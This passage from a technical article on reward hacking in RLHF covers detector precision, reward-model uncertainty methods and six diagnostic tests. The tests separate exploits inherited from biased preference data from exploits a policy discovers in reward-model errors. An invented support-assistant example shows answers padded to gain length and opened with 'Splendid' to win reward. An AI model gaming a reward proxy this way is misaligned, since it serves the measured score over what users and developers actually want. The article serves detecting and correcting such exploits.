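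More than 90% of the outputs the method flagged were hacked (its precision). Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random hacked output as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, was 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for thresholds on the proxy reward. Guessing would give 0.5.

A detector's precision depends on how common hacking is. If a detector catches 80% of hacked answers and wrongly flags 8% of ordinary ones, 91% of its flags are correct when half of all answers are hacked, but only 9% are correct when 1% of answers are hacked. A detector tested late in training, when an exploit is widespread, can therefore be much less precise at the start, when a warning would be most useful. Beigi and colleagues' method also needs examples of the hack in advance, and the reward it reconstructs describes how the policy changed but doesn't explain why.

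Other methods estimate how uncertain a reward model is. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) treats disagreement among reward models trained with different seeds or data splits as a sign that an answer is unfamiliar. This method fails when all the models make the same mistake. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) gives each answer a range of possible rewards, and reports detecting both inconsistent labels and unfamiliar answers better than earlier methods. Inconsistent labels can make a reward model uncertain even about answers well within its training data, so the two sources of uncertainty should be measured separately. *RewardUQ* (2026) requires such models to make accurate predictions and give confidence bounds that match the true preference probabilities.

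Uncertainty and distance can differ, as they did in the three runs by Sahoo and colleagues, so distance is worth measuring separately. One approach in the survey by Wang and colleagues divides a reward model's internal features into those that reflect real preferences and those that capture confounders such as verbosity. This division bears more directly than distance on where an exploit came from.

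### The tests side by side

| Test | Inherited exploit | Discovered exploit | Offline extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Link to winning | Usually clear | None, or too few pairs to tell | None, or too few pairs to tell |
| 2. Matched responses | Bonus inside the data's range | Bonus only outside the range | High implicit reward, often no bonus from a separate reward model |
| 3. Offline training | Appears in most runs | Stays rare | Appears, but may vary between runs |
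| 4. New reward models | Bonus survives new seeds and bases | Bonus often changes, especially with the base | Does not apply, since no live reward model took part |
| 5. New annotators | Original-style annotators often like it, careful judges do not | Neither group likes it | Neither group likes it |
| 6. Distance from the data | Often small | Usually large | Usually large |

Suppose the support company trains its assistant online. The average answer grows from 90 words to 260, and the share of answers that open with "Splendid" rises to 35%. The company runs all six tests. All numbers in this example, including those in the next table, are invented.

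| Test | Long answers | "Splendid" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Among equally clear pairs, an answer 100 words longer wins 61% of the time | No answer in the pairs opens this way |
| 2 | 100 words of padding add 0.5 points, within the 300-word range | The word adds 3.0 points, "Certainly" adds 0.1 |
| 3 | Average length reaches 160 to 180 words in all five DPO runs | 0 of 5,000 answers |
| 4 | Padding adds 0.4 to 0.6 points in all 12 refits | 2.7 to 3.2 points in eight refits on the same base, −0.2 to 0.2 in four refits on other bases |
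| 5 | Original-style annotators choose the padded version 60% of the time, technicians 49% | Annotators choose the version with the word 42% of the time, technicians 41% |
| 6 | 2% lie farther out than 99% of training answers | 64% do, against 3% of the policy's other answers |

The long answers are an inherited exploit. The labels imply a bonus of 0.45 points per 100 words, close to what the reward model gives, and offline training also produces long answers. Test 5 suggests that the annotators were biased, since the technicians saw no benefit in the padding. The company could add pairs that technicians judged as ties to the preference data, or penalize length.

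Opening with "Splendid" is a discovered exploit, and test 4 traces the error to the base model. Eight reward models refitted with new seeds or data kept almost the whole bonus, so an ensemble of them would have kept it too. Averaging the old reward model's score with that of one trained from a different base model would cut the bonus to about 1.5 points, and taking the lower of the two scores would remove most of it. The company could also add preference pairs that differ only in the opening word.

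### Cases that no single test settles

Leakage can make the simplest version of test 1 misleading, because a reward model may penalize length even when winners and losers are equally long on average. A plain count then makes the exploit look discovered, even though the penalty appears within the data's range in test 2 and again in offline training. Holding clarity fixed in test 1 reveals the link between length and preference if the company can measure clarity well. If it can't, balancing the data and refitting the reward model is safer than trusting the regression.

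Neutral data can also carry a trait. In the Olmo 3 experiments on sycophancy, the change came from the choice of models that wrote the answers, but tests 1 and 3 together would suggest extrapolation. Repeating test 3 with answers from other models identifies the cause, which can't be found by counting a feature in the existing answers.

An exploit is both inherited and discovered when a preference learned from the data is pushed beyond the range the data covers, as in the 2,000-word router answer. Test 1 shows a link, test 3 shows some growth offline, and test 6 places the answers far from the data. Asking annotators only whether they like longer answers would add to the confusion, because their reply depends on how long the answers are.

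Here the tests work better when applied to each part of the length range separately. Up to 300 words, the reward model's scores match the annotators' preference for fuller answers, so there is nothing to correct. Between 300 and 2,000 words, the score keeps rising with length, but people start to prefer shorter answers. Training on comparisons collected in that upper range would teach the reward model to stop rewarding extra length there, without removing the preference for fuller answers that it correctly learned from the original pairs.
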